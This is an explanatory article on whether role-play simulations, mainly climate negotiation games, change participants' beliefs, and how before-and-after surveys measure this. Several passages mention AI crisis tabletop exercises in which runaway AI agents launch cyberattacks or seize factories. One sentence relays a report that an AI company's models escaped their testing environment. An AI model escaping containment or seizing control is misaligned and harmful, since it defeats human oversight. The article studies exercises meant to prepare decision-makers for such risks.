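# Do role-play simulations change what participants believe? Evidence from climate and policy exercises, and what it implies for AI crisis exercises

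## Role-play simulations and how belief change is measured

A role-play simulation is an exercise in which participants act as assigned decision-makers and see the consequences of their choices. For example, students might spend an afternoon as oil executives and energy ministers at a mock United Nations summit, or civil servants might spend two hours as a cabinet dealing with a failing power grid. Role-play simulations overlap with serious games and tabletop exercises. A serious game is a game, on a screen or in person, designed to teach or persuade and not only to entertain. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based crisis simulation, usually a few hours long, in which participants respond to a scenario that organisers reveal in stages.

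Some organisers of role-play simulations only want to teach a subject or rehearse a procedure, while others also want participants to change their opinions and act on them. The online description of the *World Climate Simulation Game*, a mock climate negotiation from Climate Interactive, a non-profit group that builds climate simulators, lists "a compelling sense of urgency" among the things players take away. Surveys and experiments can test whether players gain that sense of urgency, but the answer depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

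### What happens in a session

Climate Interactive's *Climate Action Simulation Facilitator’s Guide* (2026) covers a typical session almost minute by minute. The exercise suits 20 to 50 people and lasts two to four hours. Its one goal is a plan that keeps global warming well below 2°C.

The facilitator first welcomes participants out of character and spends 5 to 15 minutes briefing them on climate change and the rules of play. Participants then form six teams, including conventional energy companies, clean technology firms, world governments and an activist group called the Climate Justice Hawks, and each team reads a sheet about its interests. Climate Interactive advises facilitators to place people in the team least like their real position, so that environmentalists speak for coal and oil. The facilitator leaves, puts on a jacket or scarf, and returns as the UN Secretary-General to open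 the summit. The rich delegations get tablecloths and snacks, while the Hawks sit on the floor, even at events for business people.

Teams then make decisions in rounds. In each round, they confer for 10 to 20 minutes, and each team proposes one action to the whole room, such as a price on carbon emissions. The facilitator enters the proposal into En-ROADS, a computer model of the world's energy use and climate, and everyone gets feedback by watching whether the projected temperature changes. Players rarely reach the target in the first round, according to *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by a team that includes Climate Interactive's Andrew Jones. The teams then lobby one another and try again.

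The last stage is the debriefing, a guided discussion of 30 to 60 minutes in which participants leave their roles and say what they take from the exercise. Rooney-Varga and colleagues recommend that participants go over what happened, then work out how it relates to the real world and to their own actions. Climate Interactive's script also asks participants to spend a minute in silence imagining a better future, walk to the part of the room that stands for anger, sadness, hope or mixed feelings, hear why the facilitator is hopeful, and tell a neighbour one thing they now feel called to do. Such a debriefing combines reflection with exhortation, so if the second questionnaire is given afterwards, it measures the effects of both together with the effect of the role-play.

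### Model feedback and authored feedback

In the Climate Action Simulation, a tested computer model called En-ROADS calculates the consequences of players' decisions. Its climate component derives from a simpler model that outside scientists have reviewed, and anyone may inspect the equations. The results can surprise the person running the session as much as the players. For instance, if a team makes clean energy much cheaper, the model also raises total energy demand, which offsets some of the benefit. Players can also test the model. SERC's teaching page *World Climate Simulation* explains that participants in World Climate may propose any policy, including no action, and may change the assumptions about how the climate responds to emissions.

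Other exercises use authored feedback, meaning that a scenario writer fixes the consequences beforehand or a facilitator decides them on the spot. AI crisis exercises mostly work this way. An AI crisis exercise is a tabletop exercise or role-play about an emergency caused by advanced AI, such as humans losing control of an AI system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three in which senior officials played cabinet members. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a report that AI companies' leaders game out similar disasters. Organisers hope to change minds because they think decision-makers underrate a danger or have no plan for it.

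The loss-of-control exercise in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) has a prewritten plot in two turns. In the second turn, players learn that runaway AI agents carried out the cyberattack in the first. Facilitators have more freedom in Intelligence Rising, a game about states and companies racing to build advanced AI. One of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Players write down open-ended actions, and the facilitator decides the results, including whether a government manages to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced system is. The facilitators helped design the game, and in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) concede that the facilitators are therefore "pushing narratives in particular directions".

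How much a change in belief is worth depends on what produced it. Suppose a player comes to think that a carbon price does more than she expected, because she saw its effect on the simulated temperature curve. Someone else can check that result against other models. A player who comes to think that AI agents could seize factories has learned that a scenario writer finds this plausible. The writer may well be right, and nobody has a tested model for an event without precedent. But a questionnaire would record the same change in either case. Model feedback also depends on human judgement, since modellers choose the assumptions and the facilitator chooses which graphs to show.

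### Four kinds of change

Belief is what a person holds to be true, for example that climate change is happening. Attitude is what a person favours, such as an end to government subsidies for fossil fuels. Intent is what a person says they will do, as when a student rates herself "likely" to take political action on climate. Behaviour is what she does, such as sending a letter to her representative or attending a meeting. Rooney-Varga and colleagues asked about beliefs, attitudes and intent but did not measure behaviour, so their results cannot show whether anybody acted.

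A change in one outcome is easily mistaken for a change in another. An official may leave an exercise convinced that an AI system could escape control and still oppose new regulation, or may favour regulation and never find the time to draft it. Worry, which climate surveys often measure, is an emotion, and it can rise without a change in any of the four outcomes.

Persuasion here means a change in belief or attitude that an exercise causes in the direction its organisers intended. Backfire is a change in the opposite direction. A session meant to show that countries can cooperate backfires if it leaves players more convinced that they never will. Durability is how much of an immediate change remains weeks or months later. If a rise of 0.2 points has shrunk to 0.1 after three months, half of it has lasted.

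### How big is a change?

Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers usually convert a change into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical answer and the average.

d = (average after − average before) ÷ standard deviation

In an invented example, participants rate their concern about a risk from 1 to 4. The average is 3.0 before the session and 3.2 after, and the standard deviation is 0.8. The effect size is d = (3.2 − 3.0) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

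Participants can only answer in whole numbers, so an average of 3.2 can reflect different patterns of individual change. Perhaps one participant in five moved up a full point and the other four stayed where they were. Or perhaps 30% moved up a point and 10% moved down a point, which gives the same average and the same d. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen "after" answer is higher than a randomly chosen "before" answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.25 is therefore a small shift in the group's answers and does not mean that most participants changed their minds.

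Real results are similar to the invented one. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that average worry about climate change rose from 3.06 to 3.27 on a four-point scale. The standard deviation was 0.77 before and 0.74 after. They pooled the two by averaging the squares and taking the square root, and dividing the rise by the result gives d = 0.28. The change was also highly statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce a rise that large among 171 people. Significance doesn't measure the size of an effect, though, and a small effect can easily be significant. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of each person's change instead, which would give an effect of about 0.35 for the same answers, so readers comparing two studies need to check that both used the same formula.

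### What a before-and-after survey cannot rule out

Most evaluations of role-plays ask participants the same questions before and after the exercise, with no comparison group. These surveys are cheap and fit into the session. They rely on matched respondents, the participants whose first and second answers the researcher can link. Several factors besides persuasion can affect the results.

A ceiling effect hides change when participants already score near the top of the scale and have little room to move up. Before the Climate Action Simulation, 99% of respondents believed that climate change was happening, so that question could hardly have shown a gain. Rooney-Varga and colleagues offer the same explanation for their question on whether humans are the main cause, but it is less convincing there. The share who said yes was 72% both before and after, so more than a quarter of the group could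 still have changed their minds.

Regression to the mean can look like belief change. People who give extreme first answers tend to give less extreme second answers whatever happens in between, because their first answers were extreme partly by chance. A participant whose usual level of concern is 2 might tick 1 on the first form because she is in a hurry, then tick 2 an hour later. If an evaluator picks out everyone who ticked 1 and reports that the sceptics moved most, part of that movement comes from people like her, whose beliefs did not change. The average for the whole group is less affected, unless the organisers recruited people for their extreme views.

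Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want, which is called a demand effect. After an hour with a facilitator who has explained why he is hopeful and asked everyone to name an action, participants know that the polite answer is to say they are likely to act. In the data from Rooney-Varga and colleagues, however, ratings on a scale from hopeless to hopeful rose only from 3.03 to 3.15 out of 5, too little to distinguish from chance, although participants eager to please might be expected to report more hope. This suggests that demand effects are not the whole explanation, but we can't tell from it how much they added to the answers about political action.

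Outside events are a serious problem when weeks separate the two questionnaires, but a minor one when participants answer both in one afternoon. For example, officials might answer a first questionnaire on AI risk, take part in an exercise ten days later and answer the second questionnaire the week after. If news breaks in between that an AI company's models have escaped their testing environment, as Tom's Hardware reports OpenAI's did, concern may rise even among officials who did not take part in the exercise.

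Selective response can bias the results when the people who complete both surveys differ from those who don't. Across the five sessions that Rooney-Varga and colleagues evaluated, 173 of 344 participants supplied matched surveys. In one high school session, 4 of 65 did. If people who enjoyed the session were more willing to complete the second survey, the average change would not represent the whole group. By a rough calculation, if worry did not change among participants without matched surveys, the average rise across all participants would be about 0.10 points instead of 0.21.

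### What better designs add

A control group consists of people who do not take part, or who do something else, and who answer the same questions at the same times. Their answers show what would have happened anyway. If concern rises by 0.2 points among players and by 0.1 among the controls, only the remaining 0.1 is attributable to the exercise, and the d of 0.25 in the invented example drops to about 0.13. Outside events affect both groups, and so does regression to the mean if both groups started with similar answers. Comparing players with people who did nothing measures the combined effect of the facts, the company and the role-play, while comparing them with people who heard a lecture on the same facts measures what the role-play adds.

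A control group needs to resemble the players, and volunteers for a climate game probably differ from people who stayed away. Random assignment addresses this by choosing who plays by chance, so curiosity, politics and prior knowledge differ between the groups only by chance. These differences are small in large groups but can be substantial in exercises with a dozen players. With twelve players, twelve controls and a standard deviation of 0.8, the two groups' starting averages will differ by at least a quarter of a point in more than four out of ten random assignments, and that gap is larger than the whole effect in the invented example. Random assignment also does not remove ceiling effects, which call for harder questions or less convinced participants, or stop players from guessing what the organisers hope to hear.

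A follow-up survey weeks or months later measures whether the effect lasts, and it is the first chance to ask participants what they have done rather than what they intended to do. Demand effects may also be weaker by then, because the facilitator is no longer present and the mood of the session has faded. But fewer people reply, and more news has intervened. The control group therefore has to answer the late questionnaire too, so that researchers can distinguish a lasting effect of the simulation from an effect of the news.

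## Why taking a role might change a mind

A control group can show that a role-play changed people's minds, but not which part of it changed them. A participant in a mock climate summit argues for a position, watches a climate model respond, may feel frightened or hopeful, imagines another party's problems and sees how the rest of the room behaves. Any of these might change her views, and their effects can differ. An environmentalist who speaks for the coal industry could leave more worried about warming because of the temperature graph, or more sympathetic to coal because of her own speech.

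### Self-persuasion

Self-persuasion is a change of opinion that comes from arguments people make themselves rather than hear from others. The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had noticed that debaters often come to agree with positions they first opposed, and they tested the idea in 1954. *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (Joseph, 1970) describes their experiment in a review of early research. Participants first estimated how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be on sale that year and when a cure for the common cold would arrive. About a month later, some of them argued aloud for an assigned answer, while others only took in the same material. The speakers changed their estimates for cinemas and meat significantly more than the others did. Both groups changed their estimates for the cold cure about equally, though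 the speakers who changed theirs became more confident.

In 1956, King and Janis tested whether speaking or improvising was responsible. Every participant received a script arguing that he would soon be drafted and would serve a year longer than current draftees. One group read it silently, a second read it aloud, and a third read it silently and then improvised a talk. Only the improvisers came to accept the message significantly more, although the people who read aloud were happier with their performance.

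Later experiments often failed to find this advantage. Joseph cites an unsuccessful replication, two studies in which the quality of improvisation was unrelated to attitude change, and one in which improvisers changed less than people who imitated someone else's improvisation. In Little's *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (1972), students either improvised a speech or letter against their own view or read one. The improvisers generally changed no more than the readers, and they tended to think of more objections.

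Accepting a role may matter as much as performing it. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) told 50 students that they would write an essay supporting either general or career-focused college education, and first had them judge ten arguments on the question. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments on their side, while those who expected to argue against it accepted about as many from each side. Nobody wrote the essay, yet opinions differed by assignment. Among students who had favoured general education, those preparing to argue for career-focused education averaged 10.15 on a 20-point scale, where higher scores favour career-focused education, and those preparing to defend their own view averaged 6.87. Some of that gap may come from the second group becoming more committed to their original view.

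The order of events may also matter. According to Little, students in Greenwald's experiments did not show this even-handedness when they read the opposing arguments just before learning their role. In the Climate Action Simulation, the climate briefing comes before the teams form. If the same pattern holds there, sceptics are less open to the briefing than they would be if they already had a role.

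If role-play works by self-persuasion, players should shift modestly towards whatever they argued. The shift should last fairly well, because they worked through the reasons themselves. When a role opposes the organisers' message, the shift should work against that message. According to Joseph, Alvar Elbing found in 1967 that people who played against their own views moved towards the middle, while people whose roles matched their views became more extreme. In a more recent field experiment, debaters also moved towards the sides they were randomly assigned. Environmentalists who speak for coal and oil, as Climate Interactive advises, should therefore become slightly friendlier to fossil fuels, unless something else in the session outweighs the effect.

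### The dispute with cognitive dissonance theory

The psychologist Leon Festinger had another explanation for why people move towards what they have said. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together, such as "I believe this" and "I have just told someone the opposite". The speaker cannot take back the statement, but she can ease the discomfort by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, express the amount of dissonance as a fraction:

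dissonance = D ÷ (D + C)

Dissonance is D ÷ (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with having made the statement and C is the total weight of the thoughts that justify it. In an invented example, a private belief that conflicts with the statement has a weight of 2. If a small payment for speaking has a weight of 1, dissonance is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67. If a large payment has a weight of 8, dissonance is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.2. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that people with a weaker reason for speaking will change their minds more.

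To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks were fun. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings averaged −0.45 among students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, with 20 students in each. The difference between the $1 group and the students who had told no one converts to an effect size of about 0.78.

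The $1 students did not make more or better arguments than the $20 students, so self-persuasion through argument cannot explain this result. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student was paid scored the $20 students slightly higher on every measure.

Janis and his colleagues replied with experiments in which people changed their minds less when taking part was harder to justify. In 1965, Janis and Gilmore asked 64 students to take part in a role-play for either a public-welfare organisation or a blatantly commercial one. According to dissonance theory, the commercial sponsor should have changed more minds because working for it was harder to justify, but role-players changed their minds more for the welfare sponsor. Elms and Janis found a similar pattern when 125 students made the case for sending Americans to university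 in the Soviet Union, and argued that people who feel good about a task consider their own arguments with a more open mind. Jack Brehm, defending dissonance theory, objected that an unpleasant sponsor had probably made students more resistant to changing their minds before they wrote anything.

The largest test, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories. Some students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees after a reminder that they were free to refuse, some were simply told to write the same essay, and others wrote about a neutral topic. Dissonance theory predicts more change among students who chose freely, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. But the first two groups' final attitudes were almost identical (d = −0.03). Students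 who freely argued for higher fees did end up more favourable to them than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26).

In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the essay effect tends to support the core idea of dissonance theory. That reading is generous, because students who wrote about fees also spent more time thinking about them, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of thinking. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, from BCcampus, explains self-perception as the idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. That idea also has difficulty explaining why choice had no effect. The result is useful to organisers, though, because players in a simulation rarely choose their roles, and it appears that arguing an assigned side can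 still shift attitudes a little.

The replication also shows how much small studies and before-and-after surveys can mislead. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of roughly 0.64 to be statistically significant, so the early experiments could detect only large effects. Support for higher fees rose by 1.00 point among the students who freely argued for them, but it also rose by 0.47 points among those who wrote about something else. Without this neutral group, the essay's effect would have looked about twice as large as it was.

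### Fear, urgency and hope

Janis and Leon Mann made role-playing much more vivid in 1965. They recruited 26 women aged 18 to 23 for an experiment on smoking, apparently without revealing its purpose. Fourteen played a lung cancer patient in five scenes: worrying in the waiting room, hearing the diagnosis, waiting while the doctor phoned for a hospital bed, discussing her admission, and talking with him about what causes the disease. The other women listened to a recording of a session. On average, the role-players cut their smoking by 10.5 cigarettes a day and the listeners by 4.8.

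Mann and Janis interviewed the women again over the following 18 months, and the role-players consistently smoked significantly less than the listeners. The US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking received wide publicity during that time, and both groups cut down further. A separate group of smokers who had neither acted nor listened cut down only temporarily. The session may have prepared people to take later news seriously, which a survey that same day could not have detected. But the original groups were so small that a few women quitting or relapsing could have changed the averages substantially.

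The role-players improvised and also felt much more fear than the listeners, so the experiment does not separate self-persuasion from emotion. Mann tried to separate them in 1967 with 64 men and women. Some played the cancer patient, some played a tobacco addict whom the doctor shamed, and others argued the case for quitting. According to Joseph, the desire to smoke less rose by a comparatively large amount in the fear role, moderately in the shame role and very little in the argument role. That favours emotion over self-persuasion as the cause of changes in intent. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because the later differences in how much people smoked were not statistically significant.

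If role-play changes minds mainly through emotion, worry and intent to act should rise sharply right after a session, while factual beliefs should hardly change. Surveys of World Climate players fit this prediction in one respect, since players' intent to act rose with their sense of urgency and not with their knowledge. The effect should also fade with the mood unless people act on it quickly. That is harder for someone frightened by climate change or a runaway AI system than for a frightened smoker, who can refuse the next cigarette.

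Fear can also backfire when people see no way to respond. *The Motive to Maintain a Consistent Self*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, uses smokers to explain that people who cannot easily change a belief or the habit that conflicts with it usually add a thought that reconciles the two. A worried official might tell herself that another department must be handling the problem. Organisers try to prevent this by offering hope, but hope hardly rose in the Climate Action Simulation.

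### Learning from consequences

Experiential learning means that people act, observe the result, work out why it happened and try again. Suppose a player expects planting trees alone to keep warming below 2°C. The facilitator enters the policy, and the projected temperature barely falls. The player has to work out why she was wrong, and she may revise what she believes about trees. A lecturer could have told her the same thing, but she would not have committed to a prediction first.

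Other players provide feedback too. *The Effectiveness of Experiential Methods in Training and Education*, a research review, lists continuous feedback and the chance to test ideas about human behaviour among the supposed benefits of role-playing. A delegate who expects rich countries to pay for clean energy learns something when they refuse. But the people refusing may be students who have read a one-page brief, so their reaction is weaker evidence about real governments than a reviewed climate model is about temperature.

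If players learn from consequences, those who were badly wrong should change their beliefs a lot, and those who were already right should barely change theirs. The simulation should directly change only the beliefs that its model tests, and any effect on attitudes should be indirect. A player who understands why a result happened can work it out again months later, whereas one who remembers only a number will probably forget it.

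Backfire can be sensible in this case. Supporters of a policy should become less enthusiastic if it turns out to do little, and players who miss the target in every round may conclude that nobody can reach it.

### Understanding another party

In perspective-taking, a player works out how a situation looks to someone with different interests and constraints. A European student who plays India's delegation has to explain to the other players why a poor country might refuse early emission cuts. She may come to see the refusal as reasonable without becoming more worried about the climate.

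Alan Elms studied which people role-play affects most. He had 80 smokers either play a non-smoker urging others to quit or listen to someone else play the part, and he measured how vividly each smoker could imagine holding a different attitude. Among male role-players, this ability correlated 0.69 with attitude change at a delayed test, compared with 0.18 among male listeners (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Elms tried several personality measures and only this one showed a clear relationship in men, so the result may be partly due to chance.

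Long-term roles can change attitudes substantially. Seymour Lieberman surveyed 2,354 factory workers and returned 15 months later, after 23 had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards. The new foremen had become more favourable to management and the new stewards more favourable to the union, compared with similar workers who had stayed in their old jobs. Foremen who later lost the post tended to return to their old attitudes. Playing a minister for an afternoon should have a much weaker effect, because a real job brings pay, new colleagues and months of practice, while the simulated role ends within hours at the debriefing.

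Perspective-taking should therefore moderately change what players believe about the party they represented, and perhaps make them blame it less. Their understanding of the party may last, but any sympathy that depends on playing the role should fade. Perspective-taking works against the organisers' aims if players understand everyone's reasons for refusing so well that they stop expecting an agreement.

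### The influence of the group

Participants also watch one another. An executive who privately considers an AI emergency far-fetched may reconsider after seeing the head of security take the scenario seriously. Colleagues who take part together may learn as much about each other's views as about the danger.

The early experiments disagree about how much approval matters. W. A. Scott had students debate against their own opinions and then announced rigged votes. Students told they had won moved towards the side they had argued, but those told they had lost did not. Greenbaum (1966), in *Effect of Situational and Personality Variables on Improvisation and Attitude Change*, gave speakers five levels of praise or criticism and found no overall effect. People with little need for approval changed more than those with a strong need, immediately and two weeks later. The opposite would have been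 more likely if participants had merely been trying to please.

Promises made in front of others may have more lasting effects. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, 1992) cites studies in which a public commitment led people to use less energy for six months or more. In Climate Interactive's closing exercise, each participant tells a neighbour what they feel called to do, which is a mild version of such a commitment.

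If social influence changes minds, people in the same room should change together, by an amount that depends on who is there. The change should last longer in a team that continues to meet than among strangers who go home. The exercise should backfire when a respected colleague treats it as a joke.

### Why a role-play might fail

In *Attitude Change*, a review of persuasion research, Wood (2000) identifies three motives that lead people to change their attitudes or resist changing them: concern for themselves, concern for other people and the rewards those people control, and concern for an accurate view of the world.

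People who feel steered may cling to their opinion, or move further from the intended one, to protect their freedom to decide. Psychologists call this reactance. In Janis and Gilmore's study, role-playing changed fewer minds when the sponsor was commercial, and Little suggests that role-playing may only have an advantage over reading when its sponsor seems well-meaning. Reactance is a particular risk with authored feedback. An executive who sees a facilitator overrule a sensible precaution to keep the crisis going has good reason to distrust the lesson.

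Other players resist because the lesson threatens their identity. An oil engineer who accepts the case for closing oil fields must also accept an uncomfortable conclusion about her career, and it is easier to find fault with the model. Such people are often the ones organisers most want to persuade, but they may never properly take up the role. In the experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, about one student in ten refused to write the essay or ignored its instructions, and the researchers warn that people with the strongest attitudes are the most likely to do so.

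Players can also engage fully with a scenario and dismiss it afterwards as fiction. Janis and Mann reasoned that smokers usually protect themselves by treating cancer as remote, and that acting out the diagnosis removes this protection. But their participants knew that real smokers received that diagnosis, whereas a minister who has watched AI agents take over factories in a scenario can attribute the takeover to the writer's imagination. She may then rate the exercise as excellent without changing her estimate of the danger.

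### Telling the explanations apart

Most sessions involve several of these processes at once, but researchers can look for results that one explanation predicts and the others do not.

| What to compare | Result to look for | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Players who argued opposite sides in one session | Their attitudes move apart, each towards the side argued | Self-persuasion |
| Players and spectators who saw the same model results | Spectators correct their factual beliefs about as much as players | Learning from consequences |
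| Changes in knowledge, worry and intent | Intent rises with worry, whether or not knowledge improves | Emotion |
| Beliefs about the danger and about other parties | Players understand the party they represented better but are no more worried | Perspective-taking |
| Several sessions that used the same script | People in one room change together, and rooms differ | Social influence |

Follow-up surveys can also test these explanations. If emotion caused the change, intent to act should drop soonest among people who took no action in the first few days. If social influence caused it, colleagues who still work together should keep more of the change than strangers do. If learning from consequences caused it, players who can explain the model's result should keep more of the change than those who can only recall it.

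When a session reduces support for climate policy, knowing whose support fell can help explain why. If it fell mainly among those who played the energy companies, they were probably persuaded by their own arguments. A fall across a whole group that missed its temperature target suggests that players came to see the task as hopeless. If support fell among people who distrusted the organisers from the start, the cause may be reactance.

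## Before-and-after surveys of climate negotiation role-plays

More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played World Climate between August 2015 and May 2018, and its developers and other researchers have together surveyed players in dozens of sessions. On average, players leave somewhat more worried, better informed and more willing to act than when they arrived. It is less clear how much of the change comes from the role-play, and whether the change is as large among sceptics as some results suggest.

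### A World Climate session

Players represent six delegations to UN climate talks: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each player gets a two-page memo about their delegation's emissions, negotiating goals, public opinion and exposure to climate damage. As in the Climate Action Simulation, a facilitator playing a senior UN official gives a short talk on climate science, and everyone's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C.

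Each delegation decides when its fossil-fuel emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides how much effort to put into protecting and planting forests, and how much money to give to or request from the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. After the negotiations, a member of each delegation gives a short speech. The facilitator then enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs in about a second on a laptop. Its results closely match temperature and greenhouse gas records since 1850 and the projections of much larger models.

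Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, write that in their experience the first round always falls short. The pledges often resemble those that countries made under the Paris Agreement, which lead to about 3.3°C of warming. The facilitator shows maps of flooded coastal cities and describes the effects on food and water. Players are often surprised that carbon dioxide keeps rising in the model even though they have agreed to cut emissions. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub:

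yearly change in CO2 in the air = emissions − removals by land and oceans

CO2 emissions are currently about twice as large as removals from the atmosphere. In round numbers, 10 units flow in each year and 5 flow out, so the level rises by 5. If countries cut emissions by a fifth, to 8 units, the level still rises by 3. With removals unchanged, it stops rising only when emissions have halved. Even highly educated adults often wrongly assume that steady emissions mean a steady level of CO2.

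The delegations then negotiate a second round, and a third if there is time, before the debriefing. The session takes one and a half to three hours.

### What changed in 39 sessions

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players before and after 39 sessions in eight countries between September 2015 and October 2017. The 2,042 participants ranged in age from 11 to over 75. Most sessions took place in schools and universities, and a study of decision-makers followed only in 2026. About 860 participants (42%) were usable cases, meaning that they had never played before, they answered at least 80% of the questions on both surveys, and the researchers could match their answers.

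The researchers combined related questions into scales from 0 to 1. The urgency scale covers worry, guilt, fear, alarm, anger and how important climate change is to the person. The hope scale covers feeling hopeful and empowered. For two kinds of knowledge, that humans cause climate change and how CO2 accumulates, the results are the shares of participants who answered correctly.

| Outcome | Before | After | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
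|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge of climate impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding of CO2 accumulation | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge that humans are the main cause | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would appear significant by luck alone. They therefore used a threshold about a hundred times stricter, and all six gains passed it easily.

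The effects are small, though, and similar effect sizes can describe different changes. Urgency rose by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Knowledge of impacts could hardly rise because most people already knew the answers. The gain in understanding CO2 accumulation is more impressive, since a net one in six participants went from wrong to right on a point that educated adults find difficult. This understanding should also improve if people learn from seeing consequences, because C-ROADS shows them the CO2 level rising while emissions fall. But the facilitator also explains accumulation using the bathtub analogy, and half the participants still answered incorrectly afterwards.

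Two of the four "intent to act" questions ask how likely participants are to discuss climate change, one with family and friends and one with peers. The other two ask about reducing their own carbon footprint and taking political action. A rise in this score may therefore reflect plans to talk about climate change as much as plans to do something about it.

Participants described a much larger change when the researchers asked them directly. On the second survey, 40% said the simulation had increased their motivation to address climate change a lot, and 41% said a little. MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018), a press release, combined these figures and reported an increase among 81% of participants. But the figure covers only the roughly 840 people whose answers the researchers analysed, so only about a third of everyone who took part are known to have reported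 an increase. People are also poor judges of how much a simulation has changed them, and the question encourages them to say yes out of politeness. The difference between their answers before and after is better evidence, and it shows a modest rise in intent.

### Urgency, knowledge and intent

Rooney-Varga and colleagues tested the assumption, made by many climate campaigns, that people will act once they know the facts. They used multiple regression to estimate how gains in urgency, hope and three kinds of knowledge were each related to gains in intent, holding the other gains constant. Participants whose urgency rose by one standard deviation more tended to show a rise in intent that was 0.34 standard deviations larger. The figure for hope was 0.19. None of the three kinds of knowledge had a significant link with intent.

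The emotional explanation of role-play predicts this result. Juliette Rooney-Varga went further and told MIT Sloan that urgency, not knowledge, was "key to sparking motivation to act". A correlation between two gains cannot establish that causal claim.

A student who has promised her friends by the end of the session that she will join a campaign may feel more urgency because she has committed herself, which is the reverse of the proposed order. Another student might like the facilitator and rate everything higher on the second form. Her urgency and intent would then rise together even if neither affected the other. She couldn't raise her knowledge score this way without knowing the right answers, so a desire to please could produce the whole pattern.

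A link was also harder to detect with the knowledge questions. Most people scored close to the maximum on impacts before they started, so their gains could not vary enough to show a clear correlation. The other two kinds of knowledge were scored only as right or wrong, which is a crude measure of how much somebody learned.

Even if the links are causal, knowledge might still matter by raising urgency, which in turn raises intent. Gains in knowledge of impacts predicted gains in urgency with a coefficient of 0.28. Multiplying this by the 0.34 coefficient between urgency and intent gives an indirect effect of about 0.10. When the researchers instead predicted knowledge from urgency, the coefficient was 0.26. The regression fits both directions about equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

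Organisers could test whether urgency drives intent by leaving the maps and the talk of damage out of a randomly chosen half of the sessions and keeping everything else the same. If urgency and intent both rose less in those sessions, that would be much better evidence that urgency drives intent, although the missing maps might have affected intent in some other way.

### Did sceptics change the most?

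Rooney-Varga and colleagues also compared participants whose initial scores were in the lowest third with those in the highest third. In the lowest third, urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 (effect size 0.86) and intent rose from 0.61 to 0.72 (effect size 0.85). In the highest third, both scores fell slightly. The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect and concluded that the simulation works for people who start with little engagement.

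A ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because the third of participants who started out most hopeful averaged 0.78, well short of the maximum of 1, and still fell to 0.76. Regression to the mean would produce this drop, and it would also raise the average of the lowest third.

The size of this effect depends on how consistently people answer when nothing has happened in between. Call the correlation between their two sets of answers r, where 1 means perfectly consistent. The lowest third on urgency started 0.15 below the average, so without any session their score would be expected to rise by

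(1 − r) × 0.15

The lowest third gained 0.10 points, compared with 0.05 for participants as a whole. If r is 0.67, regression to the mean accounts for all of the extra 0.05 points, and the session affected the lowest third no more than anybody else. If r is 0.9, regression to the mean accounts for only about 0.015 points, so most of the extra gain is real.

The published figures imply that the first and second urgency scores correlated at about 0.67. But the session would lower the correlation if it affected some people more than others, so this number is not enough to choose between the two readings. A control group that answered the questions twice without playing would provide the missing value of r.

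The effect size of 0.86 is also somewhat inflated because it was calculated with the standard deviation within the lowest third. That standard deviation is small because people in the group resemble one another. Dividing the same rise by the standard deviation for all participants gives about 0.77.

#### Comparing participants by political values

Regression to the mean affects comparisons between political groups less. When researchers group people by their politics rather than by their first answers about climate change, an unusually high or low climate answer is about as likely in either group. The results for free-market supporters are therefore more informative than those for the lowest third.

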